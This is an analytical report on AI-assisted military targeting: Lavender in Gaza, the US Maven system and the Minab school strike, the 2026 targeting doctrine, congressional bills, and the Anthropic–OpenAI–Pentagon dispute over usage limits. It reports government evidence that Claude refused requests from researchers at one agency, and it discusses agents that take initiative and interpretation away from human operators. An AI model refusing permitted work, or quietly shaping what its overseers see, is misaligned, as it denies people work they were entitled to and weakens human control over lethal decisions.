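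Some officers defended the arrangement. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. In an opinion piece for Israel National News, which Lebanon24 summarised, Amy Neustein argues that Israel had to work quickly because of the hostages and foreign pressure to shorten the war, and that human analysts also make mistakes and have biases. Both points are fair and justify using software to sort intelligence, but they make a weaker case for dropping the human check, because an analyst with several minutes and access to the evidence could catch some of the program's mistakes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* also reports no indication that the army had a process for correcting the model while it was in use.

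### Software or command policy

Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told +972 that the technology was a problem but that humans decided how to use it. The officers' account supports him at nearly every step. Commanders decided that any member of Hamas's armed wing, not just senior figures as before, could be a target at home. They set the number of civilian deaths they would accept and chose unguided bombs. B. said that when too few people scored above the threshold for attack, the army lowered it because superiors kept demanding more targets.

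A stricter limit on civilian deaths was enough to stop attacks that the same target lists would otherwise have led to. The best evidence comes from the week when the limit fell from 15 to five. B. said this made it "really difficult for us to attack", because a strike was no longer possible when the whole family was home. No change to the software at that time has been reported.

The scale of the bombing also points to policy. The IDF said it had struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, or about 430 a day. At Kochavi's rate of 100 a day, the targeting division would have produced 3,500 in that time. The rest must have come from targets already on file, faster production, or a broader definition of a target. In the first five days, half of the 2,687 targets were what the army calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. +972's sources say the army struck them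 to put pressure on civilians, while the air force's chief of staff said each had a legitimate military target. Those strikes came before the reported approval of Lavender's lists.

TRT Haber relays a further claim from +972 and Local Call about the first 48 hours. When the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi reportedly answered that these were the approved targets, and Netanyahu told him to flatten buildings regardless. If the exchange took place, the demand for targets came from the top of the government. But the evidence is weak, because it is a second-hand report from a hostile broadcaster.

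The software was still important. Before the war, officers had to establish by hand that a person was a senior militant, find his address and learn when he was home, which was manageable for a few dozen people. After commanders extended the policy to tens of thousands, they could not have carried it out at that speed without automation. The software also affected who died. A man with the same name and nickname as a militant, or with a militant's old phone, was at risk because of how the program matched data, whatever the limit on civilian deaths.

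So commanders' rules probably did more than the software to determine how many people died, while the software made it possible to apply those rules to so many homes and influenced which ones. The threshold was part of both the rules and the software, because it was a program setting and whoever lowered it was deciding who counted as an enemy.

Part of this history was open policy. In his book, Sariel called people a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, although he left the final decision to attack with a human. The army also made a definite decision to rely on Lavender's lists. Other parts look more like creep, such as the checks that officers dropped once the program seemed reliable, or the 1,200 names that one officer added by himself. The history does not look like evasion of a limit on autonomy, since no such limit applied and nobody has produced evidence that the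 army divided the functions to avoid one.

### Evidence since 2025

*Naza*, a documentary by Yuval Abraham and Rachel Szor that won a special jury prize in Venice in September 2026, adds soldiers' accounts of the army's methods to the existing testimony. The logs that would show how long officers spent on each target, and how often they rejected one, are still not public.

Claims about the companies involved are less specific. *Palantir AI technologies used in Israeli attacks, say reports* (Akcan, Oran and Gultekin Karahacioglu, 2026) cites a non-governmental organisation's statement that Israel used technology from Palantir, an American data company, directly in attacks on Gaza. Palantir denied the allegations and said its work in Israel predated the war. It had agreed in January 2024 to support Israel's "war-related missions", without disclosing which systems it would supply. None of this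 establishes that Palantir built or ran any of the four programs.

TRT Haber, relaying +972 and Local Call, reports that by August 2026 the Israeli army had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks, and that no senior officer had stood trial. It also reports that when a strike killed someone the software had flagged, the army recorded that person as a "terrorist". If so, the army's casualty records could not show how often Lavender was wrong.

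## The US Maven system and the 2026 targeting doctrine

In Gaza, Israeli officers sometimes copied and pasted names from one program to the next. The American military has put most of the equivalent steps into a single system, Maven, which combines sensor data, suggests targets and weapons, and passes approved plans to the forces that carry them out. Maven cannot fire weapons, and officially a person makes every decision to attack while the software only supports it.

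### From labelling video to planning strikes

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video from its drones. At first, the software only marked objects such as vehicles and people in footage from the campaign against Islamic State, so that analysts could find them faster. Google worked on the project but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, which American forces now use, under a contract worth $1.3 billion, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

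The 2017 Maven project fell outside Directive 3000.09 because labelling video is not a weapon function. Today's system does far more, but it probably falls outside the directive too because it serves many kinds of weapon. Maven could therefore grow from a video tool into a strike planner without any addition clearly triggering a senior review.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps did much to turn Maven into a targeting tool through its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the corps and reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using Maven could roughly match the targeting cell of more than 2,000 staff used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

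That is a ratio of 100 to one, but the comparison is loose, partly because a wrong nomination in an exercise kills nobody. The staff of 2003 also had older computers and more handovers between offices, so part of the saving may come from ordinary software rather than AI. Equal output also does not show that the decisions were equally good. The corps also set itself a goal of 1,000 good targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people shared these equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

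*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a Palantir video from March in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven was deployed across the entire department.

### Where people act in the workflow

In the same video, Stanley showed how Maven identifies a possible target and moves it into a workflow for military leaders to consider. He said staff used to need eight or nine systems for this and were "literally moving detections left and right". The table combines his demonstration with press descriptions. Public accounts are vague about several of the human steps, so parts of the last column describe what a targeting staff would normally do.

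| Step | What Maven does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals | Decides what to watch; keeps the target databases up to date |
| Identify | Classifies objects as possible targets | Accepts or discards a detection |
| Nominate | Puts the detection into the workflow and ranks it by importance | Chooses which nominations to develop |
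| Assign a weapon | Recommends weapons and drafts a strike package | Picks an option or asks for another |
| Justify | Drafts a legal justification | Checks the draft |
| Authorise | Officially nothing | A commander approves or refuses |
| Pass the order | Sends the approved plan to the striking unit | The unit accepts the plan and fires |

When people moved detections between systems by hand, each transfer gave someone another look at the detection. No rule counted those looks as a safeguard, so nobody had to work out what the targeting process would lose without them. The work was also dull and led to typing errors, and few of the people who did it would want it back.

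Military Times reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, ranks the targets and drafts the legal justifications. (Anthropic and the Pentagon have since gone to court over how the military may use Claude.) If one model ranks a target highly and also drafts the case for striking it, the legal draft is not an independent check on the ranking. A lawyer could find an error in the ranking by going back to the underlying intelligence, but probably not by only editing the draft.

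Human review matters at the identification step, where analysts discard Maven's bad detections. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, puts the system's accuracy in identifying objects at roughly 60%. Bloomberg published the same figure in early 2024, from an Army comparison in which soldiers were 84% accurate, so it may be out of date. If it still holds, Maven mislabels about 400 of every 1,000 objects, and a commander who struck everything it flagged would waste many missiles.

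### The war with Iran

Lyngaas writes that the US military has used AI more in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, than in any earlier conflict. Most of what is known about AI's part in choosing targets comes from unnamed sources. Lyngaas's sources said tools including Claude went through data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Military Times, relying on the Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Many of the targets may therefore have come from elsewhere, such as files that planners prepared before the war.

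Officials have confirmed less. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the campaign's commander, as saying that AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", which describes processing information, not proposing targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Some members of Congress seemed to know no more than the public. *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, from the Iranian outlet Mehr News Agency, quotes a senator who saw "no reason to believe" that AI had any part in the targeting but wanted to know "for a fact".

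Hegseth's claim is consistent with everything the unnamed sources described, because flagging a target is not deciding to kill. American law does little to restrict flagging. Lyngaas reports that it makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the chain they may use AI. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told him the question was how fast one chooses to "run with scissors", and that the Pentagon had chosen to sprint.

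### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials counted at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, while other reports give about 175. The school, which had its own website by 2026, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016.

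Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) cites a New York Times report on Pentagon investigators' preliminary finding that American forces hit the school by mistake while attacking the base. People briefed on the findings told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had fed outdated data into Maven.

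None of this establishes whether software proposed the school as a target. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth whether Maven had identified it and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. Military Times reported on 24 March that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation, and Lyngaas treated AI's role as an open question in May. The evidence does not support claims that AI chose the school or that it had no part.

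Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, thinks the missile simply flew to the coordinates it was given. If so, the weapon selected nothing and the mistake was made entirely before launch. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar quoted by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, says some people failed to update a database and others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". The first claim is consistent with the reported findings. The second is plausible, but nobody has published how long anyone spent on the file, and an outdated database can also mislead staff who work slowly.

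If the database still listed the building as part of the base, each later step would have repeated the error. The planning software would have treated the building as military when assigning a missile, and a legal draft would have cited its military use. An officer who read the whole file carefully would have found it consistent. Catching the mistake required checking a source outside the file, such as a recent satellite image or the school's website, and extra review time would have helped only if the officer used it for that.

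Software might do such a check better than a tired officer. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that linking more systems and adding more AI could help fix targeting problems. One example was an automatic comparison with public sites such as Google Maps that would flag anomalies for a person to examine. This is a good argument for automation, in this case a use of AI that slows a strike down.

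### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine describes how the American armed forces decide what to fire at. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it. The new version is unclassified but not public, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the new text and described it in June, in an article that NDTV republished.

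The most disputed passage, in a new chapter on the future of targeting, describes current practice as "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions", and predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The publication also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

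This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. The size of that change depends on what "actions" means. If the AI only initiates a search, for example by sending a drone to look at a suspicious vehicle, the change is modest. If it initiates an attack, the system would normally count as an autonomous weapon system and would need senior review under Directive 3000.09, unless an exemption applied. The passages that Bloomberg quotes fit either reading. Doctrine guides how forces work and does not cancel a policy that requires a review.

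The doctrine also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, whatever tools they use. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions that AI has helped to shape, but does not supply them. Bloomberg does not mention any minimum review time or any cap on the number of nominations per officer. Commanders have to judge for themselves how much reliance on AI is too much.

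The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision came out of a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. It was therefore not a hurried response to Iran. The Joint Staff also said that new material on reducing civilian harm was one of the key updates. A Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets".

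The official's statement does not contradict the new chapter, because the statement concerns the present and the chapter concerns the future. The statement is also probably true in the Pentagon's own terms. Maven ranks possible targets and a person then decides, so it does not select them "autonomously" if selecting means deciding. The claim is harder to defend if selecting means identifying a target for engagement, as in the 2023 directive, because Maven's purpose is to identify possible targets. The phrase "critical operational decisions" is just as ambiguous. It presumably covers approving a strike, but it may not cover choosing which 50 of 1,000 detections reach the commander.

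A rule on linked systems would fit well in targeting doctrine because, unlike the directive, the doctrine covers the whole process from finding a target to striking it, including software in a headquarters that serves many weapons. Bloomberg reports that the new edition uses this broader scope mainly to prepare for more automation. On that account, the Pentagon is permitting more automation rather than evading its rules, though in a document the public cannot read.

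Congress had discussed this combination a month before Bloomberg's report. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* recounts a hearing on 19 May about the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget the Pentagon wanted to raise from $225 million to $55 billion. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, said the department was integrating AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace that Directive 3000.09 "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating", but his examples were vehicles that hunt for mines in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors in space that must hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. These are single systems with an obvious reason for autonomy, and they do not address the link between targeting software and weapons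 that Ernst had raised.

### Agents that decide what to look for

On 25 June, the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced that it would field new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Stanley described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out the steps towards a goal it is given, rather than answering one request at a time as simpler programs do.

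Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo and the University of Iowa, makes an argument in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) that suggests Stanley's two promises conflict, though she does not discuss his network. She is concerned with agents built on large language models and used for data fusion, the merging of reports from many sensors into one picture. With older fusion software, engineers had to decide in advance what would trigger an alert, such as a vehicle crossing a perimeter. A commander can instead tell an agent in plain words to find out which of several trucks is carrying a hostage, and the agent works out how.

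This shifts initiative from the operator to the machine. If the evidence for a target looks weak, the agent can send another sensor or try a different kind of analysis without consulting its operator. It also decides when to ask a person. Programmers can write rules for that decision, but in the systems Davidovic has in mind, a language model interprets them.

Interpretation also shifts from the operator to the agent. If a radar measures a vehicle at 45 mph and a camera measures one at 38 mph, an agent may conclude that both are tracking the same vehicle and that delay and viewing angle explain the difference. This is often right, and it keeps duplicates off the operator's screen. But if there were two vehicles, the operator sees only one and has no reason to suspect a second.

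Davidovic adds that an agent breaks a commander's goal into smaller goals and reorders them as the situation changes, so its version of the commander's intent may drift from the original. The agent also retains information from earlier events. It may reclassify an area that it rated as quiet six hours ago as a threat because new radar data resemble a pattern that came before an earlier ambush. The same data can therefore produce different results on different days, and an observer may be unable to tell whether the agent used information that its operator lacked or made a mistake.

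Davidovic sets a modest standard for human judgment, requiring only that a person's judgment be part of the explanation of why the attack happened. Physical control does not meet this standard, and neither does a signature without which the attack would not have happened. She argues that if agents decide what the data mean and which objects deserve attention, their decisions mostly explain why one target was struck and not another.

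She expects the objection that a human still approves the strike, and answers it with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor charges the innocent man. Most people would attribute this to the officer's omission, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

The analogy supports her view that a signature can explain very little, but it does not establish her whole argument. Commanders relied on filtered information long before AI, because intelligence staffs have always chosen what to pass up. Few people would conclude that a general who reads a staff summary exercises no judgment. The difference must be that a general can question an analyst, and the army can discipline one who hides evidence. Davidovic argues that language models are more opaque, which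 makes questioning them less useful. That seems right for now, but how much less useful has to be tested. An officer with ten minutes and access to the raw video could also check the agent's work, as a careful prosecutor might have asked for the suspect's whereabouts.

Two other objections concern judgment exercised away from the decision itself. The first is that engineers and testers use their judgment before deployment, but Davidovic thinks this is too remote from any particular strike to explain it. The second is that supervisors could watch the agents in real time. She takes this proposal seriously, but no person could follow that much processing. The supervisors would need another AI to watch for them, and they would be judging its reports rather than the facts about the target.

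Her recommendations soften the conclusion. She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and proposes, among other things, safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. For example, a fixed rule might block any nomination that relies on imagery taken before a set date, whatever the agent concludes. If rules like that work, people can keep some of the initiative she fears they will lose. She also wants governments to limit how far removed a person's judgment may be from the outcome, and to stop treating human approval as the main safeguard where it can't be effective.

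Stanley promises human judgment in the targeting decision, while Davidovic is concerned with everything that determines what the decision is about. The announcement did not give the details needed to tell which account better describes the Pentagon's network, such as whether the agents only fetch what an analyst requests or also judge what is relevant. Davidovic concedes that it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. No public evidence shows that her main example, Anduril's battle-management software Lattice, has a language-model agent at its core. But she points to the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, which plans agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

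The strike on the school in Minab partly supports her argument. If the reported findings are right, a database entry explains the strike better than the approval does. But people were responsible for that entry, and no agent had to take over anyone's judgment for the approval process to leave it uncorrected.

### Senator Kelly's amendment

In June 2026 Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona and former Navy combat pilot, had a provision added to the Senate's annual defence bill. The committee's text would require the military to design and use the relevant systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The Arms Control Association reports that the provision largely follows the bill by Senators Coons and Reed and adds substantial parts of one that Kelly had written with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

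O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that the amendment would block the removal of humans from the kill chain, effectively overriding President Trump's June memorandum, which ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. The quoted wording does not go that far, because a commander can be responsible for a strike without having chosen the target, as commanders already are when a subordinate chooses it. The committee also largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of lethal autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

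The more practical clauses may matter more than the phrase about responsibility. The Pentagon would have to let operators stop a system, provide fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the repository covered targeting software, investigators would have some of the data they need to estimate how often people catch bad target nominations.

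MeriTalk describes rival bills from other Democrats. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would bar autonomous systems from lethal strikes without human authorisation, which would not affect Maven because a commander authorises each strike. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require new reviews when a weapon system's AI capabilities change significantly. This addresses gradual growth in those capabilities more directly, but only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems.

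The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it although it contained his own provision, citing its $1.15 trillion price and Trump's decision to go to war with Iran without Congress. On 14 July the full Senate failed to open debate on the bill, voting 50–46 when 60 votes were needed. The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 to 212.

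While the bill was stalled, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot write legislation, held a hearing on 16 September. Military Times reported that witnesses, including Anna Mysyshyn, said human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI takes a greater role in targeting. The Senate text would require records of target selection, which could help show whether there was control in a given case if they also included what the approving officer saw and for how long.

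In mid-November, staff from the two armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that leaders expected to release the final package within days, so it was not yet known whether the provision would survive. If Congress passes nothing before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under Democratic majorities. Jack Reed, whose bill supplied most of the Senate's wording, would then be in line to chair the committee that drafts the next bill.

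## Limits set by AI companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, refused to let the US military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by excluding the company from defence contracts.

A supplier's contract term can cover targeting software that Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't, because the term applies wherever the customer uses the model. But the customer can reject the term or buy from a competitor, and the supplier can't enforce it without knowing how the customer uses the model.

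### The dispute

Anthropic began working with the Pentagon in 2024. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing, describes a usage policy with an addendum for government customers. The addendum broadly prohibited using Claude in connection with "lethal autonomous warfare" and domestic mass surveillance, among other things, and Anthropic says the Pentagon did not object at the time. In September 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic offered to relax its terms but would not give up those two limits.

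On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either use the Defense Production Act to commandeer Claude or designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic's chief executive refused two days later. On 27 February, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation but required Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

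Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which led to two court cases. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that in August a federal judge in California ruled against the designation made under one statute and called it "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) how both rulings can stand. The California judge held that the statute in her case requires a bad motive, which Anthropic did not have, while the appeals court held that the other statute does not require one. The dissenting judge thought both statutes require a bad motive.

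On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the request still appeared to be pending at the start of December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts. Under Secretary Emil Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

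### What the companies' wording covers

Anthropic's chief executive gives the most exact public version of the company's limit in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He defines fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He accepts partially autonomous weapons, "like those used today in Ukraine", and says the military already used Claude for work including intelligence analysis and operational planning.

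The word "entirely" makes this limit narrow. If an officer approves each strike, a person remains in the loop and the limit does not apply, however much of the work Claude has done. Press reports that Claude ranked targets in the war with Iran therefore describe a use that Anthropic's limit allows. The limit may be narrower than the American definition of an autonomous weapon system, which includes a weapon that fires unless its supervisor stops it, because such a supervisor may not be "entirely" out of the loop.

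The older addendum may have covered more, since it barred use "in connection with" lethal autonomous warfare. That wording would include a Claude model that only supplied rankings to an otherwise automatic weapon. Michael also claimed in November that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. A ban on battlefield management would cover much of what Maven does, even with an officer approving every strike. But Anthropic says it had offered to give up everything except the two limits, so Michael may have been describing the terms before the negotiations.

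OpenAI published part of its contract with the Pentagon in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had resisted. The models "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

That last condition could leave the clause with little effect. If Directive 3000.09's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't count as requiring human control, the directive never triggers the clause, and an OpenAI model could direct an autonomous weapon that had passed senior review. OpenAI could argue that human judgment and human control mean the same thing here, but the Pentagon has avoided committing to that reading since 2012.

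The words "independently" and "direct" also narrow the clause. A model isn't acting independently if an officer approves its plan, and it may not be directing anything if it ranks targets for another program.

| What the model does | Anthropic's limit | OpenAI's published clause |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises intelligence for an analyst | Allows it | Allows it |
| Ranks targets for an officer | Allows it | Allows it |
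| Drafts a strike plan that an officer approves and another system carries out | Allows it | Allows it |
| Drafts a strike plan that another system carries out with no approval | Forbids it, if Claude counts as part of the weapon | Unclear; depends on "direct" and on whether policy requires human control |

OpenAI's contract goes further than Anthropic's limit in one respect, because it repeats the directive's requirement to test AI used in semi-autonomous as well as autonomous systems. Whether this requirement covers a model used at a headquarters again depends on whether the software is part of a weapon system.

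OpenAI also says that its contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the condition about human control has no date. This matters because Trump has since ordered an update of the directive.

OpenAI has publicly promised that its technology will not be used "to direct autonomous weapons systems", a simpler and broader commitment than its contract clause. It repeated the promise in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After critics complained about vague terms, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language to the contract on 2 March, but the addition concerns domestic surveillance and does not mention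 weapons.

In his statement, Amodei treats surveillance and weapons differently. He warns that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full picture of a person's life, which is an argument for judging the combination rather than its parts. He does not apply this reasoning to his limit on weapons, although a chain of harmless-looking steps can add up in much the same way. One possible defence of the difference is that an officer asked to approve a strike can still refuse, while nobody has to approve the assembled picture. This defence is weaker the less chance the officer has to check the file.

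### Keeping the model in the cloud

OpenAI also relies on the agreement's cloud-only limit as a safeguard. It argues that fully autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", meaning that the model would have to run on a device in the field, such as a drone, rather than in a data centre.

Cloud-only deployment rules out running a model on board the weapon. A drone that relies on a cloud model loses access to it if jamming cuts the link. Delay also makes it harder to steer a drone from the cloud. If it took three seconds to send video to a data centre, run the model and return an instruction, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would move about 42 metres in that time, and the drone would probably miss.

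But a machine can select a weapon's target without being on the weapon. In the fully automatic version of the invented strike, the classifier and the planning software could both run in a data centre, and the launcher would need nothing more advanced than a radio. A three-second delay makes no difference when the target is a building, or when the missile has its own seeker to follow a moving target. The American definition of an autonomous weapon system also depends on what the system does, not on where its software runs.

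OpenAI's claim therefore holds for steering a weapon in its last seconds, but not in general. Elsewhere in the same text, the company is more careful, saying only that on edge devices "there could be a possibility" of use in autonomous lethal weapons. A model in the cloud can also rank targets or draft plans for an officer, which is the more common arrangement and is allowed by the contract.

### What a supplier can see

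A better reason to keep a model in the cloud is that the supplier can monitor its use, but Anthropic told the appeals court that it cannot do this once a partner company's platform runs Claude in military operations. At that point, it said, it has no access to the model, no direct view of how the military uses it and no means of enforcing the usage policy. It can influence the model only before deployment. Anthropic made this argument to counter the Pentagon's accusation that it wanted an "operational veto", and it is a strong rebuttal. It also means that the limit depended on the customer keeping its word, and that Anthropic might well have learned only from news reports if someone had connected Claude's target rankings to an automatic launcher.

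OpenAI kept more control. It runs and can update the filters and monitoring programs around its models, and it has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances involved in the work. The company says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

That is plausible for some uses. A monitoring program could probably catch a request to steer a drone into a crowd. It would have more trouble with a request to rank 40 vehicles by military value and return their coordinates, because the request and the answer look the same whether an officer studies the list for ten minutes or another program sends the first coordinates straight to a launcher. Requests that arrive every two seconds all night, faster than anyone could read the answers, might be an indirect sign that no one is reviewing them. A cleared engineer could also ask where the list goes, but the published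 terms do not give OpenAI a right to inspect the rest of the chain.

The model's role can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic states in its filing that some configurations let Claude carry out open-ended tasks with little further user input. A customer could turn a summarising tool into one step of an automatic chain by rewriting the software around it.

A contract that covered the combination of automated steps with target recommendations would require the customer to disclose what receives the model's output, whether a person acts on it first, and when either changes. The register of capabilities that Conn and colleagues propose for developers would include much of this information. But armed forces have good reasons not to show a private company their whole targeting chain, so a government inspector may be better placed to check it.

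### What NSPM-11 requires of contractors

Trump issued the memorandum NSPM-11 in June, while both lawsuits were under way. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the military depends, disable or degrade the system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy. The requirement extends to subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

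Breaking Defense interprets the termination clause as aimed at Anthropic, and notes that the exceptions leave room for Claude Mythos, the company's cybersecurity model, which the National Security Agency was using. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* also interprets the clause as covering companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memorandum prohibits a capability to prevent use but does not mention usage terms. A promise in a contract is not obviously such a capability, especially if the supplier has no access to the model.

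On a literal reading, the prohibition covers OpenAI's safeguards more clearly than Anthropic's, because a company that runs the model on its own terms and can update the filters around it can block a request in the middle of an operation. But the outcome may depend on whether "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" applies to the whole list or just to changes. If it applies to the whole list, filters that the Pentagon has accepted would be allowed. OpenAI restated its limits a month after the memorandum, so it evidently did not think the order had ended them. Still, the memorandum discourages the kind of control that would let a supplier notice a breach.

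### Who should set the limit

The argument against supplier limits starts from democratic accountability. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. It also argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage. A practical objection is that if every supplier wrote its own rules, what an army could do would depend on whose model it had bought.

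Both companies accept limits on their role in military decisions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and OpenAI's July principles say that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". Anthropic also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. When a company refuses to sell for one purpose, the government can still set its own policy and buy elsewhere, as the Pentagon quickly did.

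Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the company's limits ever interfered with an operation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. But according to Steptoe, the government gave the appeals court evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. The court found it reasonable to worry that lives could be lost if a model refused requests during a mission. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model. The judges relied instead on Anthropic's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to send updates.

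The case for supplier limits is that a developer has usually seen its model fail in more ways than any customer has. Amodei's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly that current models are not reliable enough. He did not oppose such weapons permanently and thought they might prove critical to national defence. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that developers will stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

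The government's own case partly supports Anthropic on reliability. At the May hearing, one of the judges who later ruled for the Pentagon called Claude "unpredictable" and another called it a "black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They saw this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude. It is at least as good a reason not to let any language model choose targets without a person.

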